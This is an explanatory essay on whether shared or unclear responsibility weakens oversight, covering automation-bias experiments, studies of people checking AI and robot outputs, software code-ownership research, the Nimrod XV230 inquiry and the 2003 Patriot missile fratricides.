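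Unlike engines, guards also know about each other, and may slacken because they expect someone else to stay alert, which Sagan calls "social shirking". People may also take more risks because they have a backup, and Sagan uses this to explain part of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Four managers at the company that made the booster rockets dropped their objections to a launch in freezing weather after an official reminded them that a second rubber seal backed up the first, but the cold affected both seals. Other accounts put more weight on pressure to launch, or on NASA's gradual acceptance of risky practices. A hospital security team could make the same mistake if it lowered the threshold because it expected the list of exempt machines to protect the important ones.

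Bunn, replying in the same journal, agreed that guards are not like independent machine parts but objected that Sagan's result depends on the numbers chosen. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. When Bunn instead lowered everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level with each new guard, total protection rose far above Sagan's peak and never collapsed. With a 5% reduction, it rose to almost 100%. A traitor who would be a serious problem among five guards may not be one among twenty, and a larger force also makes some protections possible, such as always having two people present wherever a single traitor could cause a catastrophe.

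Neither side had measurements of how much guards shirk. Bunn proposed collecting them from the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage. At the Stanford panel in 2017, Sagan said the exchange had made both of them realise how little good empirical work there was on insider threats.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's ideas in a computer simulation. Adding guards backfired when some of them were infiltrators, whereas shirking alone only wasted effort. Security reached its target when managers' capacity to supervise the guards grew with their number. These results also rest on assumed numbers, but they suggest that extra checkers need someone to oversee them.

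Extra checks help most when they are independent. If a car has two brake circuits that each fail one time in ten, and neither failure affects the other, both will fail only one time in a hundred. In the hospital, a clinical engineer would be a better second reviewer of the threshold than another member of the security team, who would probably overlook the same things as the first. Somebody still has to choose that reviewer and decide what to do when the two reviewers disagree.

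## Do people take less care when responsibility is shared or vague?

The volunteer's dilemma is about whether anyone acts. Checking a machine's work is different because it goes on for hours, the machine is usually right, and a person can perform the steps while paying little attention. Psychologists have run experiments on this kind of checking since the 1990s, at first mainly with pilots in mind. Some experiments varied who was accountable for the result, and others varied how many people shared the job.

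### What people miss when a machine is also watching

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking other information. People make an omission error when they overlook a problem because the aid raised no alarm, and a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the aid that other information contradicts. An analyst at the hospital would make a commission error by approving the disconnection of a healthy pump server without checking the update schedule.

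*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students at a simulated flight display. They had to stay aligned with a moving target using a joystick, and press the right button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right. Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

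On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although a look at the map or gauges would have shown that each was wrong.

Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid got right, but about two fewer on the events where it gave no prompt and four fewer where its instructions were wrong, for a net gain of about five. At the same rates, an aid that was wrong on about 20% of events instead of 12% would bring no gain, though people would probably trust such an aid less. The total also counts every error as equally serious. A security tool that handles routine alarms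 well but fails on unusual ones could improve a hospital's average while making its most serious incidents more likely.

Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. The correlation with omission errors was 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. People may take less care when they feel that the machine is responsible for the result. But the students gave these answers after the task, and someone who had relied on the aid throughout might well describe that as handing over responsibility.

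Experienced professionals can also fail to correct a machine's errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's exercise that came with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the pupil's five answers were right, so the teachers could easily work out the fair grade, which was 8 in some cases and 2 in others. The researchers told each teacher, at random, either that a colleague had suggested the grade or that an AI system had.

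When the suggested grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were about 1.4 points from the fair grade if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague, and about 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, so people do not simply defer to machines.

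Goulas and colleagues also asked the teachers how competent and how responsible the grader seemed. In separate analyses, competence ratings accounted for about 73% of the effect of the AI label on harsh grades, and responsibility ratings for about 47%, but these shares overlap. The teachers gave the ratings after they had graded, and nobody randomly varied how responsible the grader seemed, so responsibility may not have caused any of the difference.

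### Does it help to make someone answer for the result?

Experimenters can better test whether responsibility affects care by assigning it themselves. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, in which 52 students identified targets with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but that difference disappeared among those held accountable.

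Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. This instruction had no significant effect, possibly because airline pilots already answer for every flight they make. When the researchers went back to the data, they found that the pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation better, whichever group they had been in. Feeling accountable may make pilots check more, or conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

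People may also feel more responsible without acting differently. *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment, asked 93 people, mostly students, to act as personnel managers. An AI dashboard rated ten job applicants, and each participant had to pick the best five. The dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated another, and participants could discover these errors only by opening more detailed pages. One group read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the ratings, and that they would have to explain their reasoning afterwards.

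People given the instruction scored higher on a question about whether they checked because they felt responsible (3.50 out of 5, compared with 2.64 in the control group). But they did not open significantly more pages or spend significantly longer on them, and they did not choose better applicants. They picked an average of 4.16 of the five best applicants on the first of two tasks, against 4.10 in the control group, and 4.19 on the second, against 4.46.

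A different instruction worked somewhat better. Participants who read that similar systems had made errors opened about 15 detailed pages on the first task, compared with about eight in the control group, but they did not choose significantly better applicants either. Every group already picked more than four of the five, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment was too small to detect a modest effect. Laboratory participants also tend to assume that somebody is judging them, so the control group may already have felt fairly responsible.

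*Check the box!* suggests another explanation, based on earlier research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they reached a decision, but not when they were responsible only for its outcome. If so, a hospital analyst would take more care if she had to record what she had checked before each disconnection than if she were only told she would answer for any mistake.

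Accountability may affect people's behavior even when whoever they must answer to is absent. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner and told half of them to expect an interview afterwards. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in the scores of the player and the partner, but not on the other eight measures, which included how ready people felt to justify their decisions. The other half were told that nobody was collecting data, which could have made them careless even if the promised interview had no effect.

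### Two people watching one machine

Safety-critical workplaces often have two people monitor the same system in the hope that one will catch what the other misses. Skitka tested this with another 144 students, who did the flight task as 48 pairs and 48 individuals. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons while the other helped monitor and solved multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The experimenters told both students that they were responsible for monitoring.

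Working in pairs made no significant difference to either kind of error. Across the experiment, crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six silent events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so a second person should have helped a lot. Doing sums may have distracted the co-pilots, who also had to alert the pilot to anything they saw, or each student may have left the checking to the other.

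Neither an explicit order to verify every instruction nor the word "Verify" on the display had a significant effect on commission errors. Training students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 out of six with the normal instructions to 2.59. Like the personnel managers, the students responded more to information about how machines and their users make mistakes than to a statement of their duty.

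In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, Cymek (2018) tested whether people put in less effort when they share a monitoring task, which psychologists call social loafing. In two experiments, participants did several tasks at once, one of which was to cross-check an automated process. Some worked alone. Others worked with a partner and expected only the team to be evaluated. A third group also had a partner but expected feedback on their individual performance.

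People who shared the task and expected no individual feedback made fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Even when Cymek combined what both partners found, these pairs did no better than one person. When partners expected individual feedback, each did about as well as someone working alone, and together they did better than one person.

A 25% drop in each person's performance would not normally cancel the benefit of having a partner. Suppose someone working alone finds 60% of failures. Two partners who each find 45% would together find about 70% if their efforts were independent. With the same 25% drop, a pair would do no better than one person only if that person found almost 90% of failures alone. Otherwise the partners must have tended to miss the same failures, or the experiments were too small to reveal an advantage.

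Related experiments also found that people cross-checked less when they shared the job. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, by Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 36 people did a task that imitated a chemical plant's control room. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* also found that people with a partner missed more of the unexpected failures, and that the prospect of individual feedback reduced the effect. All this work comes from one university in Berlin and uses similar tasks, so a replication by another laboratory would add more than another similar experiment there.

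Giving each member of a pair individual feedback has the same effect as a forum judging each person by their own contribution. Sharing a task seems to do the most harm when nobody can tell afterwards who did what. A hospital where two analysts share one login for approving disconnections would have this problem, and could fix it by giving each analyst a separate login, without naming a single owner.

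### A robot as the second pair of eyes

People now also share inspection work with machines. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) had 42 students search pictures of circuit boards for defects. In one condition, people worked in a "team" with a robot arm, which marked defects before passing the pictures to them for a double check. In the other, they worked alone. Participants could see only a small part of each picture sharply at a time, so the software could record where they looked.

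The robot made no mistakes for the first three-quarters of the session and then missed five defects. People working alone found 4.23 of those five on average, and people working with the robot found 3.30. Yet both groups searched about as much of each picture, took about as long, and reported similar effort and a similar sense of responsibility for the task. The people working with the robot seem to have looked at some defects without noticing them.

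This evidence is weaker than it first appears. A p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the treatment had no effect, and researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. The paper reports 0.029 for the missed defects, but that seems to count only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions gives about 0.07, above that threshold. Practice might also explain part of the result, because people working alone had spent three-quarters of the session searching for defects without help, while the others had been looking at boards with every defect already marked by the robot.

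The order of the checks may matter too. *Lean back or lean in?* describes a study by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which two people inspected chemical products one after the other. When the second inspector saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less over time and missed more of the remaining defects. That is a fairly reasonable response to a good colleague, and an AI tool that is right 99% of the time would encourage it even more. Clear responsibility may not be enough to prevent it, since a person can accept full responsibility for a check and still have good reason to expect it to find nothing.

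### A trial with 96 doctors

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) is the most direct test of how to divide responsibility between a person and an AI system. Liu and Wu recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians through a Chinese research platform and randomly assigned them to four groups. Excluding nine who failed attention checks left 24 in each group.

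Each physician diagnosed ten written cases from China's medical licensing examination, five easy and five difficult. For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating from 1 to 7, then saw a diagnosis and an explanation from GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. Physicians could revise their diagnosis if it differed from the model's, and otherwise went on to the next case.

The groups differed in what the software displayed about accountability. The full-responsibility group read that the physician was accountable, and the equal-responsibility group read that the physician shared accountability with the AI's developers. In the "dynamic" group, the software displayed a message about the physician's accountability when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group saw no message about accountability.

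| Group | Correct final diagnoses | p-value against control | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.93 | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.07 | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.004 | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference to their accuracy in the trial. But with only 24 people per group, the true effect could be anywhere from about nine percentage points worse than the control group to ten points better, so a useful benefit is still possible.

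Physicians who shared responsibility equally got about one fewer case right in every ten than the control group did. Liu and Wu treat this difference as only suggestive because its p-value is above 0.05. The equal group also did worse than the full-responsibility group, with a p-value of 0.047. But Liu and Wu made six such comparisons of accuracy, and each additional comparison makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. A common correction divides 0.05 by six, which lowers the limit to about 0.008. The dynamic group's advantage over each of the other groups is still significant at that limit, but the difference between full and equal responsibility is not.

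Equal sharing had a clearer effect on confidence, with a p-value below 0.001. The researchers measured the mismatch between confidence and accuracy by converting each confidence rating to a scale from 0 to 1, scoring each diagnosis as 1 if correct and 0 if not, and taking the difference. The dynamic group's figure of 0.040 would be very hard to believe if they had calculated this difference separately for each case. Its physicians got 28% of cases wrong, so they would have needed almost no confidence in nearly all of their wrong answers and almost complete confidence in the right ones.

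More likely, the researchers compared each physician's average confidence with their average accuracy. A physician who is 70% confident about every case and gets seven out of ten right would then have a perfect score of zero, even without knowing which three are wrong. If so, the dynamic group's low figure means that its members judged their overall success rate well, but it doesn't show that they could recognise their own mistakes. The equal group was probably overconfident on this measure, because its accuracy was only about 50% and underconfidence of 0.383 would imply average confidence of little more than 10%.

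The four groups were about equally accurate before they saw the AI's advice. Afterwards, the equal and dynamic groups agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the other two groups, with no significant difference between the equal and dynamic groups on either measure. So the dynamic group must have made better changes than the equal group. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right, so it is unclear how many correct diagnoses the equal group changed to wrong ones.

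The reminder may have worked because it prompted physicians to stop and think when two opinions conflicted, rather than because it made them feel responsible. A neutral message such as "please review both diagnoses" might have worked as well, but the trial did not test one or measure how responsible anyone felt. In Skitka's experiment, a prompt to verify made no difference, but it appeared with every instruction, so the students could not use it to tell when checking was worthwhile.

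A hospital could not add the dynamic reminder to just any approval screen, because the software could detect a disagreement only after the physician had committed to a diagnosis. If a security analyst sees the tool's recommendation first and then clicks "approve", the software has no independent judgement to compare it with. Asking for the analyst's judgement beforehand takes time, which may not be available when the tool must stop an intruder within seconds.

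The trial has other limits as evidence about real wards. The physicians knew which responsibility message they had received, no patient could come to harm, and ten cases are too few to show whether people would start to ignore the reminders. The equal group sizes are also slightly puzzling. The paper describes simple randomisation, which would very rarely leave exactly 24 people in all four groups after nine exclusions, so the platform may have balanced the groups in a way the paper does not describe.

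### When approval is the only option

Taking away a person's choices can weaken responsibility, just as sharing the duty to answer can. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always listed six actions. Depending on the group, an AI system left all six available or disabled some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

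People with only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than people with a choice. They also felt they had contributed less to it and understood the situation less well. Whether people had two, four or six actions made no significant difference, so a little real choice seems to have been enough to make them feel more responsible. People in the one-action group could always refuse the AI's only suggestion, but they did so in only 22 of 700 decisions.

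The restriction improved safety in the first nine situations because the remaining action was always the right one. An employer that cares only about crashes might reasonably accept that trade-off. It would be harder to justify if the human overseer is there to answer for what the drone does, because that person has formal authority but little sense of having used it. Faas and colleagues measured how responsible people felt, not how carefully they watched, and *Check the box!* found that one can change without the other.

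### Do failures cluster in software with many authors?

Laboratory experiments last an hour or two, but software projects keep years of records showing who changed each part of a program and where faults later appeared. Researchers have used these records to study ownership in a narrower sense than the one used here. They usually call the developer who made the largest share of changes to a component its owner, whether or not that person has authority over it or has to answer for it.

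In *Don't Touch My Code!*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2011) studied the software components of Windows Vista and Windows 7. They defined a minor contributor as someone who had made less than 5% of the changes to a component. Components had more failures when they had many minor contributors, and fewer when one developer had made a large share of the changes. The link between minor contributors and failures remained after the researchers controlled for each component's size, complexity and amount of change.

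Security flaws seem to follow a similar pattern. In *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, Meneely and Williams (2009) examined the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that programmers around the world help write. Files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a known vulnerability as files changed by fewer. This goes against the saying that enough eyes will find every bug, although files with more developers may also have had more of their flaws found.

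Files with many developers may have more vulnerabilities because complex files attract more developers and would have more flaws whoever wrote them. Suppose a program has 1,000 simple files, of which 1% contain a vulnerability, and 100 complex files, of which 20% do, and that the number of developers doesn't affect either rate. Nine or more developers have worked on 5% of the simple files and 90% of the complex ones. About 13% of the 140 files with nine or more developers would then contain a vulnerability, compared with about 1.2% of the other 960. The first group would be about 11 times as likely to be vulnerable, even though the extra developers had done no harm.

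Statistical adjustment, such as Bird and colleagues used, reduces this problem but cannot remove it, because no simple measure captures everything that makes a component difficult. Attempts to repeat the Windows result have had mixed results. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc (2014), in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, studied seven open-source Java projects and found a weak relationship at best. The size of a component mattered much more than who had worked on it. Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, found the original relationship again in four Microsoft products, for individual files and folders.

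The pattern may therefore depend on how Microsoft organises its work. A minor contributor there might be an engineer from another team hurriedly changing unfamiliar code, while on an open-source project it might be a volunteer making a small correction that an experienced maintainer reviews. A company could find out more by assigning owners to only some of a set of comparable components and counting the failures in both groups, but none of these studies did so.

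## What did the Nimrod inquiry find about risk that nobody owned?

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Eighteen months earlier, the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case which concluded that the aircraft was safe. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave spent two years investigating both the crash and the failed risk assessment. Although neither involved an automated decision, his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), shows in unusual detail how an assessment can go wrong when several organisations share it.

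### How the aircraft caught fire

*Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013), a speech to the oil and gas industry, describes what happened just after XV230 took on fuel from a tanker aircraft. Within 90 seconds the crew had a fire warning and a smoke warning. The pilots turned towards Kandahar, but the fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that nobody could reach and that had no automatic extinguishers. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode.

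FlightGlobal reported that the RAF's own Board of Inquiry could not examine the wreckage because the Taliban were active in the area. The Ministry of Defence said the fire had most likely started when escaped fuel met a hot pipe in a compartment near the join between wing and fuselage, but that the board could not be absolutely certain. Haddon-Cave had no doubt that the pipe, which carried very hot air from the engines, had ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, and considered a leaking fuel-pipe coupling the next most likely source.

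Designers had created the danger in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, added a further hot-air system in about 1979, and made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989.

### Following one hazard through the safety case

The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet under Group Captain George Baber of the RAF, was responsible for producing the safety case. The team paid BAE Systems, the successor to the companies that had designed the Nimrod, to carry out the first two phases, and did the third itself. It also engaged QinetiQ, a defence technology company, as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

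In his executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 but never properly assessed it. The company left this hazard, H73 (fire from the hot-air duct), "open", meaning unresolved, and "unclassified", meaning without a risk category. It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, including some that were both. For many of these hazards, it only recommended vaguely that somebody do further work.

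At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the project team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the task. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards remained. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting, and its people asked no intelligent questions. QinetiQ later signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

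The project team did not read the reports carefully either. It had left a fairly junior person to manage the task with too little supervision, and had not properly appointed the independent safety adviser who was supposed to audit the result. It also failed to get enough input from the people who operated the aircraft.

Each organisation's involvement made it easier for the others to do less. Haddon-Cave said in his speech that the ministry assumed it could relax because it had given the safety case to the original manufacturer. The project team could also point to the approval of its independent adviser, QinetiQ, but QinetiQ had never clarified what it was supposed to check. BAE Systems recommended "further work", which left the unfinished analysis to a customer that did not know how much there was. In Cymek's laboratory experiments, two people who shared a monitoring task found no more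 failures than one person working alone. The Nimrod team may have done worse than one person would have, since someone who read the reports closely would presumably have noticed that so many hazards were still open.

In the third phase, the project team decided how to handle the remaining hazards and classed H73 as "Tolerable". Such schemes usually combine an accident's severity with its likelihood, so even a fatal hazard can pass if the assessor thinks it unlikely enough. According to Army Technology, Baber told the inquest that the team had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The Board of Inquiry also criticised the grading as too optimistic.

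Evidence against that grading already existed. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the RAF treated such incidents as one-offs, and that nobody considered what the rupture meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case. Fuel leaks were also common. The fuel system had more than 400 couplings, nine of them in the compartment where the fire started. An account published by the petroleum engineers' society SPE says the military did not analyse its maintenance records for trends, and largely tolerated leaks because it considered removing ignition sources more important. But that compartment contained an ignition source, so this approach did not protect it.

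Someone in the ministry had therefore accepted the risk of a duct fire in writing, but without a sound estimate. The Bureau of Indian Standards defines risk acceptance as an informed decision, so by its definition the ministry had not accepted the risk. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of XV230.

### Was the trouble that responsibility was diluted?

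Haddon-Cave told his 2013 audience that the ministry's safety organisation was so complicated that it led first to "a dilution of responsibility and accountability". He had found it hard to work out who was responsible for what. He said there were a great many safety committees and working parties, and that people at their meetings got more credit for agreeing than for asking awkward questions. Decisions and budgets had also moved away from the people who knew the aircraft best, leaving them in much the same position as the clinical engineers in the hospital example.

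He thought outsourcing made this worse because it can obscure who carries a risk and reduce a customer's own expertise. A ministry that has lost the staff who could judge a contractor's analysis may still have the formal authority to reject it, but it has little basis for doing so.

He also criticised "paper safety". Safety cases had become long, obscure documents that contractors produced to satisfy a rule, and auditors checked whether someone had followed the process instead of whether the conclusion was true. This can happen even when ownership is clear. The London Review of Books article compares the Nimrod case with that of a butcher whose products caused an outbreak of food poisoning. The written hazard plan was clearly his, but it made physically impossible claims about how fast he cooled meat, and the inspectors who visited him missed them.

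After the crash, Haddon-Cave was able to establish who had done what on the Nimrod. He singled out ten people for significant criticism: three at BAE Systems, three in the project team, two at QinetiQ and two of the ministry's most senior logistics officers. The September 11 commission, by contrast, declined to judge individuals. Haddon-Cave judged each person by their own contribution, which is roughly the approach Bovens considers fairest. Before the crash, however, nobody with the authority to ground or alter the aircraft had been made to look closely at H73.

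Airworthiness had formal owners, because the ministry delegated it down a chain of named officers that included Baber. A series of reforms had made about 100 project teams largely self-sufficient and removed layers of management above them to "empower" their leaders. Haddon-Cave's chapter on these reforms, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* (2009), reports that Baber felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed the senior tier directly above him, and that others described his job as "awesome" in its scope. The reforms made ownership clearer on paper by giving one person more authority, but they also left him with more to look after and fewer people to question him. The "dilution" in the chapter's title therefore refers mainly to weaker oversight and expertise, not to a lack of named owners.

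### Columbia, and Vaughan's rival explanation

Haddon-Cave counted 12 parallels between the Nimrod and the space shuttle Columbia, which broke up on re-entry in 2003, killing seven astronauts, after insulating foam had damaged its wing at launch. Two of the parallels, outsourcing to contractors and the dilution of risk management, bear directly on who owns a risk. Others concern money and staffing, such as cuts, constant reorganisation and tired employees, and several concern attitudes, including a "can do" culture and optimism based on past success. Such parallels are easy to find once an investigator knows that both organisations had a disaster, and many organisations with the same traits have never had one.

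One item on the list comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Scott Sagan attributes part of that disaster to managers' confidence in a backup seal. Vaughan's work suggests an earlier cause, which is that NASA had come to accept damage to the seals. Hot gas had eroded them on earlier flights, which was not supposed to happen. The shuttles returned safely, so engineers began to regard some erosion as acceptable and judged later damage against that new standard instead of the original design. NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) uses her term for this, the normalisation of deviance, and applies it to the foam that repeatedly struck Columbia's wing.

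If Vaughan is right, a clear owner may make little difference, because the owner learns the same idea of what is normal as everyone else. NASA had staff whose job was to question risks, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that they often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. In *History As Cause*, the board held that individuals remain accountable for their actions, but that NASA could not solve its problems just by replacing people. NASA's own follow-up study still concluded that everyone must clearly understand who has responsibility, authority and accountability, so NASA evidently saw ownership as part of the problem.

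These three sources agree partly because they all draw on Vaughan's theory. She largely wrote the board's chapter on history, and Haddon-Cave then compared the Nimrod with Columbia and used her term to describe the RAF's tolerance of fuel leaks.

The history of H73 gives some support to both explanations. Beliefs about what counted as a normal leak do little to explain BAE Systems' silence about the open hazards or QinetiQ's approval of reports it had not read. Those failures did damage because each organisation relied on the others. But the project team made its own decision when it graded H73, and it still chose "Tolerable". A single owner who shared the general confidence in the aircraft could easily have done the same.

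### Budget cuts, reorganisation and 30 years of flying

Haddon-Cave also blamed financial pressure. After a defence review in 1998, the ministry's new logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years, while the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the Nimrod. A team reviewing the fleet's airworthiness warned in 1998 of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level" comment unsupported by evidence.

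He thought that these pressures partly explained the failures of Baber and a colleague, Wing Commander Michael Eagles, but did not excuse them, because both men gave more attention to savings than to the safety case. Cuts are a weaker explanation for the failures of the two contractors, which were not subject to the ministry's savings target, although a tight contract might have had a similar effect. Delays in buying a replacement also mattered, because without them XV230 would probably have been out of service by 2006.

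The belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" affected all three organisations. Haddon-Cave thought it fatally undermined the safety case, since people who already believe an aircraft is safe tend to treat its assessment as paperwork. A good record is evidence of safety, but it is weaker evidence about rare disasters than people tend to think. Suppose a fleet has made 30,000 flights without a catastrophic fire. If the true chance of a fire were 1 in 10,000 per flight, the chance of such a clean record would be only about 5%. If the true chance were 1 in 30,000, the chance of a clean record would be about 37%, so the record could not rule out that level of risk, even though a fire in the next 30,000 flights would then be more likely than not.

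The Nimrod's 30-year record was even weaker evidence because the aircraft had changed. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, the RAF used the fleet more heavily from the late 1990s, and the aircraft's parts were ageing. Much of that record therefore came from safer conditions than those XV230 flew in.

Critics dispute when the trouble began. A campaigner's web page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, argues that Haddon-Cave ignored evidence of systemic failures going back to the mid-1980s and wrongly blamed officers who served after 1998. A companion page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, adds that Baber should have inherited a continuous safety case and did more than his predecessors by commissioning one. The author is plainly partisan. But if nobody had maintained the fleet's safety case for years before the cuts and reorganisation,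 those changes cannot be the whole explanation, and the lack of an owner becomes a more important one.

BAE Systems also objected, saying in a statement that the cause of the accident would "never finally be determined" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). That uncertainty concerns how the fuel escaped more than how the assessment went wrong. Wherever the fuel came from, the safety case did not include a proper assessment of the fire hazard in that compartment.

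Many of Haddon-Cave's 84 recommendations aimed to clarify responsibility and simplify procedures, and the government accepted almost all of them. The ministry later introduced duty holders, named people who are personally accountable for risk to life. Haddon-Cave also wanted the ministry to bring safety cases back in-house, shorten them, and call them "risk cases", so that writers would start by looking for danger instead of setting out to prove the aircraft was safe.

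## What do accidents with automated systems show about ownership?

People made all the decisions that led to the loss of the Nimrod, so accidents in which software made a fatal decision are a more direct test of whether unclear ownership is dangerous. Investigators have described several of these accidents in detail, including the shooting down of two allied aircraft by Patriot missile batteries in 2003, the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018.

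### A Tornado that looked like a missile

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at the hostile ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries were assigned to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar.

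In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they did, killing both airmen aboard the Tornado.

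The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to answer. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that an ordinary descent met them. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

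Several groups controlled part of the risk, and each lacked something that it needed.

| Group | What it controlled | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| RAF air and ground crew | The Tornado's identification equipment | A cockpit warning that the equipment had failed |
| Patriot crew | The decision to fire | One set of identification codes, and a wider picture of the airspace |
| Whoever set the software's criteria | What counted as a missile | Criteria suited to Iraq |
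| Airspace planners | The route home | A plan that allowed for where the Patriots could shoot |

Authority at the top was also divided. An air headquarters in Saudi Arabia had tactical control of all air defence, while the land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Army's batteries. Liaison officers connected the two.

The RAF's board of inquiry did not list unclear ownership among its eight contributory factors. The closest factor was the routing of aircraft, where the board found a breakdown in planning and communication. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators concluded that the battery had followed existing procedures and that the Tornado's equipment had failed. Caplin (2004), a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

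The failed identification checks are the best evidence that a single owner might have helped. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code and a simpler unencrypted one. The Tornado did not answer the encrypted query, and the battery had not loaded the unencrypted codes, possibly because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The first failure was on the British side and the second on the American side, so someone in charge of both might have noticed how little protection remained. But the board thought a power failure had probably disabled the Tornado's identification equipment, so the aircraft might not have answered an unencrypted query either.

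### An order that fired a missile by accident

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted a chance to double-check before a battery fired. Hawley (2017), a US Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* that they told the batteries to keep their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. In that mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

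On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the first available launcher fired automatically. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

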